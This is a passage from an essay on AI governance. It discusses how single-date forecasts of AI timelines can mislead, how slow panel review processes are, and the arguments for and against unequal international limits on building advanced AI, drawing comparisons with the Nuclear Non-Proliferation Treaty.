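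A single date for AI could mislead in the same way. Suppose a panel thinks there is a 30% chance that progress slows and dangerous systems arrive in 15 years, a 50% chance that it continues and they arrive in six, and a 20% chance that it accelerates and they arrive in two. The average is 7.9 years. A government that needs three years to build a testing institute would have a 20% chance of being too late even if it started today, but from the average alone it might conclude that it could wait almost five years. The pooling rules discussed earlier would each give a different single figure, and none would show that risk.

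Governments approve each of the climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line, so states that may have to act on a summary have had a chance to challenge it. But the panel's last full cycle took about eight years, which is too slow to address Amodei's worry about a botnet in the next 6–12 months.

### Unequal limits: the case from uncertainty

An agreement on advanced AI might let a few states or companies build the most capable systems and forbid everyone else from doing so. Disagreement among insiders can count for or against such an agreement, depending on which side bears the burden of proof.

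Some people think that a wide range of estimates justifies limits if it includes catastrophe. In October 2025, Hinton and Bengio signed a statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Under that rule, disagreement among experts would keep the ban in force. The argument is that extinction is irreversible, while a ban can be lifted if it proves unnecessary.

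Amodei's position contains the strongest reply. He thinks pausing AI is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Delay therefore has its own bad outcomes, including deaths from diseases that AI might have helped to cure, and a range of outcomes that includes those could equally be a reason to hurry. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* asks him to say whether he would want a pause if every relevant country joined, which is a good question for any insider who advises a government. An agreement that covered China would remove Amodei's first reason but not the other two, and insiders disagree about whether companies can build AI safely.

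Uncertainty also supports equal limits better than unequal ones. If nobody knows whether superintelligence would be controllable, that is as good a reason to stop a lab in California as one in India. Justifying an unequal agreement also requires showing that the permitted builders are safer than the others. People who have worked at the leading labs disagree about whether those labs act responsibly, so there is no insider consensus to support that claim.

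### Unequal limits: the demand for a checkable assessment

Others say that states should not accept unequal limits based on an assessment they cannot check. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", Alberto reports. Nadella's objection is milder and covers companies as well as countries. He wrote that pacing "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities" and needs broad representation from countries and academia. Neither objection depends on the danger being small, since a state could put the risk at 10% and still refuse a rule written by the companies and the country that would gain most from it.

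The strongest reply is that a state seeking delay can always ask for one more test, and that some of the evidence, such as a working method of attack, is too dangerous to share widely. If Amodei is right about the next year, a process that satisfies everyone could finish after the damage is done. China's labs would also have to accept inspection, and an objection from a state that refused would carry much less weight.

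Even an assessment that governments could fully check might not be enough to win every state's agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five states as nuclear powers and asks all others to forgo nuclear weapons. Nobody doubted that the weapons worked, yet India never joined and calls the treaty discriminatory. States asked to accept a permanent disadvantage want something in return, however good the evidence.

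A possible compromise is a temporary limit that applies to the leading labs first and expires unless evaluators from the restricted states have been able to examine the evidence. Embedded evaluators could make this work, but their access is still uncertain. According to thezvi, labs have let evaluators in without giving them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. A lab that limits the access of evaluators it chose will probably show less to inspectors from a rival government.
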